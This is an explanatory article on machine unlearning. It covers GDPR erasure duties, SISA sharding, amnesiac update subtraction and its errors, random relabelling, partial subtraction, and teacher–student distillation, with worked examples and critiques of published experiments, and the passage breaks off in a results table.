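# Machine unlearning without training data: amnesiac and teacher–student methods, and their limits in federated learning

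## What it means to remove a training example from a model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The surest way is to discard the model and train a new one without those examples. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) noted in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep learning model could take several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Researchers therefore look for faster, cheaper ways to get the same result, or something near it.

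Two well-known families of methods are amnesiac and teacher–student unlearning. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the changes that the unwanted examples helped to make to the model, which the developer must have stored during training. Teacher–student unlearning trains the model further to imitate a capable model on the examples it should keep and an incapable one on the examples it should lose. Both need training data or records of the training, which can make them hard to use in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without giving their data to the server that coordinates them. Whether the methods fail there depends on which data or records each one needs and who has them.

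### How an example gets into the parameters

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several labels. Its parameters, a long list of numbers, determine what it computes. Training usually starts from random values. At each step the training program draws a batch (a small group of examples), measures with a loss function how far the model's outputs lie from the correct labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That shift is an update. In symbols,

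$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $\nabla L$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training normally runs for many.

Deleting a photograph from the training data after training doesn't change the model's parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which part came from the photograph. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100, and 30 epochs, training makes 15,000 updates, and the photograph is in only 30 of the batches. But if it first appears in the tenth batch, it changes the parameters there, and all 14,990 later updates start from parameters it has already affected.

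Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give this dependence of each update on all earlier ones as a main reason why unlearning is hard. Another reason is that batches come in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters, and a difference between two models does not by itself show that their data differed. One example's influence can be estimated, but the methods require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and do not extend easily to deep networks. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, still describes each datum's contribution as diffuse and the methods for tracing it as a matter of research in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026).

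Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues point out in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that anyone who has stored the average of some numbers, and how many there were, can remove one of them exactly. For example, the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12 is 6. Multiplying 6 by 4, subtracting 12 and dividing by 3 gives 4, the average of the other three numbers. This works because each number contributes to the average independently of the rest, whereas in a neural network the effect of each training example depends on the others.

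### Why people want the effect gone

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have a controller erase personal data about them "without undue delay". A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The right applies on any of six grounds. For example, a person can have their data erased if they have withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains, or if the controller processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for free expression and legal claims. Erasure is among the data protection rights that people exercise most often, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from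 the European Data Protection Board, through which Europe's national regulators coordinate.

Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention models, so whether it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that it may, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reproduce them. A model counts as anonymous, and therefore falls outside Article 17, only if the likelihood of extracting such data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. If they find that a developer broke the law, they can order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the EDPB, therefore divides erasure into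 deleting the data and deleting their influence on the trained model.

How much a controller must do about the second job is in dispute. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two positions. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues hold that a person can demand full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. The CNIL agrees that retraining is the most effective remedy but allows a controller to refuse when the cost is disproportionate. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that properly informs users about public roles, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, and the controller must in principle offer a solution. Where retraining is disproportionate, the fallback is to filter the system's outputs, which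 leaves the data inside the model. The CNIL also warns that a refusal it accepts today may become unacceptable as unlearning improves. On that reading, a cheap and reliable method would make the duty easier to meet but also extend it to more cases.

Besides protecting privacy, a developer may want to remove examples because their labels were wrong, or because an attacker planted them to make the model misbehave, which researchers call poisoning. Removal can be less complete in these cases. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that someone repairing a poisoned model needs to undo the damage to its accuracy, while a person who has asked for erasure wants their data to have no remaining influence, harmful or harmless.

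### The standard: a model that never saw the data

The forget set is the group of training examples whose influence should be removed from the model, and the retain set is all the others. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which is the standard for judging unlearning.

A model retrained without the forget set can still label those examples correctly. If a forgotten photograph shows a cat, a model trained on thousands of other cat photographs will probably still recognize it. Unlearning that drives accuracy on the forget set to zero has therefore gone too far in most cases, and the errors may even reveal which examples were forgotten.

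Because training is random, the comparison is between distributions: the range of models that unlearning might produce, with their probabilities, against the range that retraining might produce. Exact unlearning makes the two identical. Approximate unlearning only aims to bring them close. One way of stating how close, which Mercuri and colleagues take from earlier work by Guo and colleagues, uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Let $D$ be the full training set, $F$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then for every possible $D$ and $F$, every input $x$ and every set $T$ of possible outputs,

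$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, F)(x) \in T\,] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\,A(D \setminus F)(x) \in T\,] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no result is much likelier from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, or the other way round. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "much likelier" means by more than about 10.5 per cent, plus the small allowance $\delta$. If both numbers are zero, the two models' outputs on any input have the same distribution.

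Sekhari and colleagues use a variant that compares the unlearned model with what the unlearning procedure would return if given a model trained without the forget set and an empty deletion request. With this definition, the developer doesn't have to add noise to the original training, but a procedure that always returned the same useless model would pass. Their theory rules out such procedures by also requiring good performance on new data.

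The formula resembles the definition of differential privacy, a guarantee that training limits how much any one example can affect the result. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that private training cannot replace unlearning for erasure requests, because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything.

Closeness is also much easier to prove for simple models. The proofs by Sekhari and colleagues assume a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. Some approximate methods are supported only by experimental evidence, which Mercuri and colleagues consider insufficient by itself where privacy is at stake.

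### SISA: retraining only the affected part

Exact unlearning without full retraining is possible for deep networks if the developer prepares for it before training begins. Bourtoule and colleagues do this with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard without exchanging updates between models. The system then combines the models' predictions by vote.

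When someone asks to have an example removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, because the other models never learned from it. To save more time, the developer also splits each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the parameters before adding the next slice. Retraining can then start from the last save made before the example was added.

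With $S$ shards and $R$ slices in each, the best-case speed-up for one request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 for 20 shards and 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured far smaller gains with that arrangement over several requests. They unlearned 8 examples from Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 examples from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times faster. The gains shrink because eight requests scattered at random over 20 shards affect six or seven of them on average, and 18 affect about twelve, so much of the retraining still has to be done. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that the benefit of sharding disappears once requests reach about three times the number of shards.

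Accuracy also falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The loss was under 2 percentage points on those two datasets. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection with 1,000 classes, the loss was 19.45 points and the speed-up was only 1.36 times. This accuracy measure counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the top five. Starting from models already trained on other data cut the loss to about 2 points.

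Sekhari and colleagues call SISA's notion of unlearning weaker than theirs because it requires only that the resulting model could have arisen without the forgotten data, but the formal definition in Bourtoule and colleagues is stricter than that and requires identical distributions. However, the comparison is with SISA training without the forgotten example, which produces an ensemble of small models rather than one large model trained on the whole retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the scheme to remove entire classes. SISA cannot help a developer who trained one ordinary model and receives the first deletion request afterwards.

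### Distillation, membership inference and federated averaging

Methods for that developer often rely on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1, while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

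$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

with $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. Here it is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)$, or about 0.085. A student that gave cat 0.1, dog 0.2 and fox 0.7 would score about 1.17, and a perfect copy would score zero. The order matters: with teacher and student swapped, the first figure becomes about 0.092.

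Training updates only the student to lower the divergence. The student learns more than the correct label, for instance that a particular cat image looks more like a dog than a fox. This is useful for unlearning because the teacher can be any model, including one that was never trained on the forget set. Distillation needs no labels, but it does need inputs for both models.

Researchers often test unlearning with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to assign higher probability to the correct label for examples they trained on, so the simplest attack classifies an example as a "member" when that probability exceeds a threshold. Under the common criterion Shrishak describes, a success rate near 50 per cent, which is no better than chance, counts as deletion. Shrishak calls this criterion unreliable because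 a well-developed model can resist the attack without having unlearned anything.

Federated learning changes who does the training. In each round the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to a group of clients, which might be phones or hospitals. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several steps, and returns its update $\Delta_t^k$, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. Under federated averaging, the standard scheme, the server then computes

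$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_t^k$$

where $K$ is the number of clients in the round and $n$ their total number of examples. If two hospitals take part with 300 and 100 examples, their updates get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tangle from ordinary training returns at a larger scale: a client that takes part only once still affects every later round, as Shrishak notes, because all the clients then start from parameters it helped to set. The server never receives the examples, and how much it keeps of the updates varies from system to system.

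### What an unlearning method may need

Mercuri and colleagues observe that approximate methods typically draw on the data to be removed, the data that remain, or information saved during training. Adding the case where none of these is available gives four possibilities:

1. The forget set.
2. The retain set, or some part of it.
3. Records made during training, such as saved parameters, stored updates or summary statistics.
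4. The trained model alone.

Unlearning methods differ in the data and stored records they need, and some need both. Full retraining needs the whole retain set but not the old model. SISA needs the rest of the affected shard, the saved parameters, and a record of which shard and slice held the example. Removing a number from an average requires the number and one stored statistic, the count.

Different parties may hold the forget set and the retain set. The person who asks for erasure can often supply the forget set, and Sekhari and colleagues assume that they do. A controller that deletes the record as soon as the request arrives would need that copy, because it no longer has its own. The retain set is less likely to be available. Shrishak points out that retraining assumes the developer still has the training data. Yet privacy rules may limit how long an organisation can store raw personal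 data, and the CNIL does not require a controller that cannot identify the people in its training data to keep those data just to answer later requests. An organisation can therefore lawfully have a model to correct but no data to retrain it on. In federated learning, the server lacks the training data from the first round.

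## Amnesiac unlearning: subtracting the updates that used the data

Amnesiac unlearning relies on a log of the training run, which a developer may still have after deleting the training data. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) introduced the method and appeared in 2021 at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences.

The paper also describes another method, which needs no log. The paper calls it simply "unlearning", and some later papers also call it amnesiac, though it doesn't subtract any updates. A clearer name is random relabelling.

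### Random relabelling

To remove a whole class of images, the developer gives each one a randomly chosen wrong label. To remove a few chosen examples, the developer replaces each one in the training set with a small number of wrongly labeled copies. The existing model then trains on the altered dataset for a few more iterations, until the wrong labels have weakened what it had learned about that data.

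This version needs both the forget set and the retain set. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must keep the sensitive data during the extra training, but they note that European law allows up to a month for erasure.

Relabelling trains the model to mislabel the forgotten examples, whereas a retrained model would usually still label individual forgotten examples correctly. The wrong labels can also reduce accuracy on other classes. Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, relabelled all the 3s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and continued training a small network on them. Afterwards the network recognized 97 per cent of the 2s but only 55 per cent of the 9s. They attribute the low figure for 9s to the 3s that were relabelled as 9s, which corrupted what the network had learned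 about real 9s.

### The subtraction and the records it needs

Amnesiac unlearning leaves the labels alone. Suppose training ran for $E$ epochs of $B$ batches each. Let $D_{e,b}$ be the examples in batch $b$ of epoch $e$, and let $\Delta_{e,b}$ be the update that batch produced. The final parameters are the starting ones plus all the updates:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \Delta_{e,b}$$

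To remove a forget set $F$, the developer subtracts every update whose batch contained at least one example from $F$:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{final}} - \sum_{(e,b)\,:\,D_{e,b}\cap F \neq \emptyset} \Delta_{e,b}$$

This takes two records from the original training run: an index of which examples were in which batch, and a copy of each batch's update. Whoever ran the training is the only party likely to have them. When a request arrives, the developer doesn't need the forgotten photograph itself, only its entry in the index, and doesn't need the retain set either unless the model requires repair afterwards. (A federated server that has stored each client's updates can subtract a whole client in much the same way.)

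Graves and colleagues point out that a developer who knows in advance which examples might need to be deleted needs to store only the updates from batches containing them. That would suit a company that had licensed part of its training data for a limited time, but it doesn't help when anyone in the dataset may ask for erasure.

The order of requests does not affect the subtraction. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) notes that removing two groups of examples one after the other gives the same model as removing them together. This holds only if the developer subtracts the update from each batch once, even when the batch contained examples from both groups. If the developer trains the model further between requests, the log must also include the updates from that training.

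The same paper calls amnesiac unlearning "an imperfect forgetting algorithm without guarantees". The imperfection comes from the updates that the developer leaves in place.

### Why subtraction is not retraining

Each update depends on the ones before it, so subtracting the second of three updates does not give the same model as training on only the first and third batches, as Graves and colleagues acknowledge.

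A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how large the difference can be. The loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - x$. With step size $\eta$, the update is $\eta(x - \theta)$, which moves $\theta$ towards $x$. The model starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains with $\eta = 0.5$ on the examples 2, 6 and 4, in that order. The forget set contains only the 6.

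| Step | Example | Update with the 6 | Parameter | Update without the 6 | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | +2.5 | 3.5 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.25 | 3.75 | +1.5 | 2.5 |

The trained model ends at 3.75. Subtracting the second update gives 3.75 − 2.5 = 1.25, but retraining without the 6 gives 2.5. The results differ because the third update depends on the second. In the original run, the 6 had already brought the parameter close to 4, so the last example moved it by only 0.25. Without the 6, the last example would have moved it by 1.5, which is 1.25 more, and subtracting the second update doesn't correct for this.

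The same reasoning gives a general rule for this loss. One step turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta)\theta + \eta x$. If two runs differ by $\Delta$ before a step and then use the same example, the term $\eta x$ cancels and they differ by $(1-\eta)\Delta$ afterwards. After $m$ further steps, the part of the update still present in the model is

$$(1-\eta)^m\,\Delta$$

Subtraction removes the whole of $\Delta$, so it overshoots the retrained model by

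$$\Delta\,\bigl[\,1-(1-\eta)^m\,\bigr]$$

In the example $m$ is 1, and the overshoot is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, as the table shows.

Doing nothing leaves an error of $(1-\eta)^m\Delta$, so subtraction is worse once $(1-\eta)^m$ falls below one half. With a step size of 0.5, the two errors are equal after one later step, and subtraction is worse from the second onwards. With a step size of 0.1, subtraction becomes worse after 7 later steps, and with 0.01, after 69.

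The error grows with repeated epochs. If the model trains on 2, 6 and 4 for ten epochs, it ends at about 4.29, and retraining on 2 and 4 alone gives about 3.33. But subtracting all ten updates from the 6 gives about −11.2. In every epoch, the 6 pulls the parameter up and the other two examples pull it back down. Subtraction removes the upward pulls but leaves the downward ones that offset them.

A real network won't usually behave this badly. Once it fits its training examples well, their gradients are small, so the late updates add little. Real networks also have millions of parameters, and the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. If the curvature in some direction is $h$, then $\eta h$ replaces $\eta$ in the rule. Subtraction is about right in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because an early update persists there almost unchanged, but it overshoots where the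 loss curves sharply.

Training in batches adds a further error. If a batch of 64 contains one example from the forget set, subtracting the batch's update also removes what the model learned from the other 63 in that step. Many developers also train with momentum, which mixes the gradients of earlier batches into each update. Subtracting the stored update then also removes some of what those batches contributed, and traces of the forgotten batch remain in later updates.

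### How many batches a request touches

The damage depends on how many updates the developer has to subtract. Training programs normally shuffle the examples before each epoch, so a single example is in exactly one batch per epoch, and several examples are mostly in different batches. With $N$ training examples, batches of size $b$ and a forget set of $k$ examples, the expected share of batches containing at least one of them is close to

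$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{b}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 in a hundred classes. The formula gives these approximate numbers of affected batches in each epoch:

| Dataset and batch size | Batches per epoch | One example | Ten examples | A whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 | 938 | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1.1%) | 937 (99.9%) |
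| CIFAR-100, 64 | 782 | 1 (0.1%) | 10 (1.3%) | 371 (47%) |
| CIFAR-100, 256 | 196 | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5%) | 181 (92%) |

Subtracting every update returns the model to the random parameters it had before training. If batches are shuffled, removing a whole MNIST class means subtracting nearly every update, so the model ends up very close to those initial parameters.

*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) suggests reducing the number of affected batches by grouping the examples that people are most likely to withdraw. The 500 images of a CIFAR-100 class would then fit in 8 batches of 64, about 1 per cent of all batches. But the developer must correctly guess which examples to group before training, and batches full of similar examples can make training less stable.

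### What the first experiments found

Graves and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, using MNIST and CIFAR-100. They measured accuracy, tried to reconstruct images of a forgotten class, and ran a membership inference attack.

Subtracting the updates from up to about 1 per cent of the batches had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly when more were removed. In one CIFAR-100 test that removed about 6 per cent of the batches, the model needed a recovery phase, a short period of further training on retained data, to regain its accuracy on everything else.

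With batches of 64, 1 per cent is about nine MNIST images or eight CIFAR-100 images. With batches of 256, it is two images from either dataset. This limit covers all deletion requests over the model's life combined, because the subtractions add up. Graves and colleagues therefore recommend amnesiac unlearning for a single record or a small set, and random relabelling for larger amounts.

The source of the 6 per cent figure is unclear, because Graves and colleagues do not give the batch size or explain the figure in the notes published with their code. If the forget set was a whole class, its images would have appeared in 47 per cent of the batches under ordinary shuffling with a batch size of 64. A forget set of about 48 images would have appeared in 6 per cent. The MNIST result is also hard to explain. Graves and colleagues removed an entire digit and saw only a slight dip in accuracy on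 the others, although with shuffled batches of any usual size, subtracting every update that used the digit would have left almost nothing of the training. Perhaps they grouped the examples, or subtracted only some of the updates. In either case, the test does not show that a developer could remove a class with so little loss of accuracy from a model trained in the ordinary way.

The most striking result came from the membership inference attack. Graves and colleagues trained 16 shadow models, which are models whose training data the attacker knows, to learn how a network's outputs differ between examples it trained on and examples it didn't. They then measured recall, the share of the forget set that the attack identified as training data. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

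| Stage | Further training on retained data | Random relabelling | Amnesiac unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Right after subtraction | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Low recall alone is weak evidence of unlearning. An attack that labels every example "not in the training data" has a recall of zero whatever the model has learned. Ruling this out requires the attack's accuracy on other examples, which Graves and colleagues do not report. A model damaged by subtraction is also likely to be less confident about everything, which would lower recall by itself. The figures in the table are consistent with a forget set of 119 images. With batches of 64, those images would appear in about 14 per cent of the batches, well above the share at which accuracy suffers.

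The comparison also lacks the standard that matters, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Graves and colleagues use "naive retraining" to mean further training of the existing model on the retain set, which is why its recall also starts at 0.975. An attack usually makes some false identifications, so even a model retrained from scratch might have had a recall above zero. Further training alone reached zero after three epochs, although Graves and colleagues consider that method inadequate.

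Subtraction did less well in Graves and colleagues' reconstruction test. Starting from faint noise, they adjusted an image step by step until the model classified it as the forgotten digit, a 3. Right after subtraction, the images were dark and jumbled but still hinted at the digit's shape. They became almost unrecognizable only after five to ten epochs of further training without the 3s. The researchers judged the images by eye, and they say that none of their tests measures how much information about the forgotten data remains.

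In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) compared amnesiac unlearning with retraining. They trained 27 models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under different settings, removed data from each by subtraction, and retrained each without that data. They then measured how verification error, the distance between the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models, correlated with a score for how likely a membership attack is to identify the forgotten example. The correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, so a low membership score did not indicate that the unlearned model was close to the retrained one.

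### What it costs to keep every update

Each update contains one number per model parameter, so an update for ResNet-18 takes up about 45 MB at four bytes per number. Ten epochs on MNIST with batches of 64 produce 9,380 updates, or about 420 GB. Graves and colleagues argue that storage is cheap and usually costs less than retraining a large model. But the log grows with both the size of the model and the length of training. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would add 14 GB to the log at every step.

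*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* describes a smaller log. If each batch contains the same examples in every epoch, the developer will always subtract all of that batch's updates together, and so needs to store only their sum. In the MNIST example, this would shrink the log from 420 GB to about 42 GB, but the developer could no longer reshuffle the examples between epochs.

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods in *MUBox*, mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With a ResNet-18 and batches of 256, amnesiac unlearning needed 427.99 GB of disk space, even after they cut its training from 200 epochs to 50 because they lacked the space for more. Almost all the other methods needed less than 1 GB.

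The results were also poor. After forgetting 1,000 images from one class and undergoing 20 epochs of repair, the model had a test accuracy of 69 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the retrained model. Forgetting 1,000 images drawn from all classes gave nearly the same figures. The procedure took 39 per cent as long as retraining.

This is mostly because a forget set of 1,000 images touches about 99.4 per cent of the batches when training uses shuffled batches of 256. Li and colleagues were therefore subtracting nearly all of the training and then rebuilding the model in 20 epochs. Their shorter original training may also have lowered the accuracy. The experiment used amnesiac unlearning far outside the range that its inventors recommended, so it provides little evidence about removing one or two photographs.

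### When subtraction comes close to retraining

Thudi and colleagues also worked out mathematically which training runs are easy to correct afterwards. They start from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step-by-step procedure that produces the updates, and approximate each gradient by its value at the starting parameters plus a correction for how far the model has moved since. After $t$ steps this gives

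$$\theta_t \approx \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla L(\theta_0; B_i) + \text{corrections}$$

The sum is easy to deal with. All its gradients refer to the same starting point, so their order doesn't matter, and a developer can remove an example by adding its gradients back. This needs the forgotten example and the starting parameters but no log. The corrections are the hard part. They contain the curvature of the loss, and they mix the effect of each batch with the effects of all the batches before it. Working out all the main terms that involve one example would take at least $1/b$ of the computation of the original training, where $b$ is the batch size, so Thudi and colleagues leave the corrections in and estimate how large they are:

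$$e = \eta^2\,\sigma\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\,\frac{t-1}{2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the average over training of the steepest curvature, and $\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert$ is the distance the parameters have moved. They call $e$ the unlearning error. It is small when training was short, the loss surface was fairly flat and the parameters did not move far. It is zero if there was only one step or no curvature. Similarly, in the one-parameter model, when $\eta m$ is small, the overshoot is roughly $\eta m \Delta$, which grows in proportion to the number of later steps.

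Thudi and colleagues derived the estimate, called unlearning error, for their own method, but it also predicts how well amnesiac unlearning works. Across 104 training setups, it correlated with the actual distance between the amnesiac and retrained models at 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100. A developer can therefore compare training setups without retraining anything. However, the estimate gives no threshold for an acceptable error, and the theoretical guarantee they prove for their own method does not extend to amnesiac unlearning, which uses gradients from the middle of training.

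The formula suggests that keeping a model's parameters from moving far would prepare it for later removals. Thudi and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the loss. It worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where a moderate penalty reduced a ResNet-18's unlearning error from 132 to 98 but lowered its accuracy from 77 to 73 per cent. A penalty strong enough to bring the error down to 11.5 left accuracy at 35 per cent. The method worked much better on DistilBERT, a language model already trained on general text that needed only a little more training to classify film reviews. The penalty reduced DistilBERT's distance from the retrained model after removal from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent.

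Subtraction is therefore best suited to a short period of extra training on a model that already works, when only the data from that period might have to be removed. All these experiments used plain SGD, without momentum, a changing learning rate or randomly altered copies of the images. Developers normally use these techniques because they raise accuracy, and the same ResNet-18 code reaches 93 per cent with them.

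### Subtracting only part of each update

If subtracting a whole update takes out too much, subtracting part of it may come closer. In the three-example model, removing half of the second update gives 3.75 − 1.25 = 2.5, exactly the retrained value. Gogineni and Nadimi's partial amnesiac unlearning does something similar in a deep network. Before storing an update, the developer sets a large share of its entries to zero, layer by layer:

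$$\tilde\Delta_{l} = P_{l} \odot \Delta_{l}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the part of the update for layer $l$, $P_l$ is a grid of ones and zeros of the same size, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The model still trains with the full update. When a request arrives, the developer subtracts only the entries kept in the log.

Gogineni and Nadimi discard more of the logged updates in the early layers (for example, 90 per cent) than in the last ones (40 to 50 per cent). Early layers detect general features that all classes share, so subtracting less there does less harm to the retained classes. Discarding entries at random worked better than discarding the smallest ones. If only the smallest are discarded, the largest changes stay in the log, and subtracting them removes the most important features from the model.

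On average the log took 75 per cent less space, which would bring the 420 GB of the MNIST example down to about 105 GB. Accuracy on the retained classes also held up far better than with full subtraction. Gogineni and Nadimi removed one class from each of several datasets and did no further training. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Retrained model | Amnesiac unlearning | Partial amnesiac unlearning |
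|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), LeNet | 97.80 | 65.89 | 97.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), ResNet-18 | 73.61 | 13.64 | 73.72 |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG19 | 93.72 | 22.29 | 90.12 |
| OrganAMNIST (CT scans), AlexNet | 87.71 | 40.73 | 81.30 |

In every case the model's accuracy on the forgotten class was zero. That is the right target for a whole class, because a model trained without a class cannot predict it. Gogineni and Nadimi found the largest share they could discard by raising it for as long as this accuracy stayed at zero. This procedure would not work for one person's photograph, because a model retrained without the photograph would often still label it correctly. The developer would therefore have no obvious way to tell how much of each update to subtract.

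Zero accuracy is also limited evidence that the information is gone. The random grid does not separate an update's information about the forget set from its information about the other examples in the batch, so part of both remains in the model. Gogineni and Nadimi name membership inference as a key measure in their introduction, but they report only accuracies and maps of which parts of an image the network responds to.

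Partial amnesiac unlearning skips the recovery phase, so it doesn't need the retain set. It still needs the index of batches and a stored update for each one, so the developer must start the log before training begins. Gogineni and Nadimi applied the same idea to random relabelling, which needs no log. Training on the wrong labels then changes only some of the weights in each layer at a time. On SVHN with VGG19, this raised accuracy on the retained classes from 81 to 89 per cent.

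## Unlearning with a competent and an incompetent teacher

A developer who kept no log of the training run has no recorded updates to subtract, but may still have the training data. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed a method for this situation in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (AAAI 2023). The method briefly trains a student model by distillation from two teachers. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent teacher is an untrained network with random parameters. The student starts as a copy of the original model, then learns to match the competent teacher on retained examples and the incompetent teacher on those to be forgotten.

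### The loss, and one step with numbers

Each example $x$ has an unlearning label $l$, which is 1 if the example belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set. Let $T_c(x)$, $T_i(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the output probabilities of the competent teacher, the incompetent teacher and the student. The loss is

$$L(x, l) = (1-l)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T_c(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr) + l\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T_i(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr)$$

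Suppose the student gives a photograph it should forget probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox, while the incompetent teacher gives each class about one third. The student computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives 0.567 for cat, −0.263 for dog and −0.303 for fox. Training moves against the gradient, so the score for cat falls and the other two rise. If one step subtracted these values from the logits, the probabilities would become about 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, and the divergence would drop from 0.99 to 0.55.

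A real step changes the network's parameters, which also produce the scores for every other cat, so the method needs the retained examples. They have no effect at first because the student and the competent teacher are still identical, which makes the divergence between them zero. Once the forgotten examples have shifted the parameters, the retained examples pull the student's other answers back to where they were.

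Random relabelling produces a larger gradient on the same photograph. Averaged over many draws, a random wrong label is equivalent to a target of 0 for cat and one half for each of the other two classes, which gives a gradient of 0.90, −0.43 and −0.47. Training on this target pushes the probability of cat towards zero, whereas the incompetent teacher's target lowers it only to chance.

Chance-level predictions are still the wrong target for most single photographs, since a retrained model would usually recognize the cat. With enough training on this loss, the student would give nearly even probabilities for every forgotten example. How closely it matches the retrained model therefore depends partly on stopping training at the right time, which the loss doesn't indicate.

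### What the developer must have

The method uses the whole forget set and part of the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues used 30 per cent of the retain set and trained the student for one epoch. The method needs the original model but no records of its training, and it places no conditions on how that model was trained. The loss uses the inputs and which set each one belongs to, but not the correct labels.

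They report that unlearning with a random teacher was about 70 times faster than retraining. But whoever runs it must have the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept at the same time, which is possible for a company with its own training set but not for a federated server. Later methods try to relax this requirement. Gated knowledge transfer uses artificial inputs, and FedQUIT builds a "virtual teacher" from the shared model's outputs on the departing client's device.

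### How close it came to retraining

The hardest image test used CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into 20 groups of five. Chundawat and colleagues trained networks to predict only the group, such as "people" or "vehicles", and then removed one of the five classes inside a group. The network had to lose rockets, for example, without losing the other vehicles. These are the accuracies on the forgotten class, in per cent, for ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network:

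| Forgotten class | ResNet-18: original | Retrained | Two teachers | Transformer: original | Retrained | Two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 82 | 3 | 2 | 98 | 9 | 17 |
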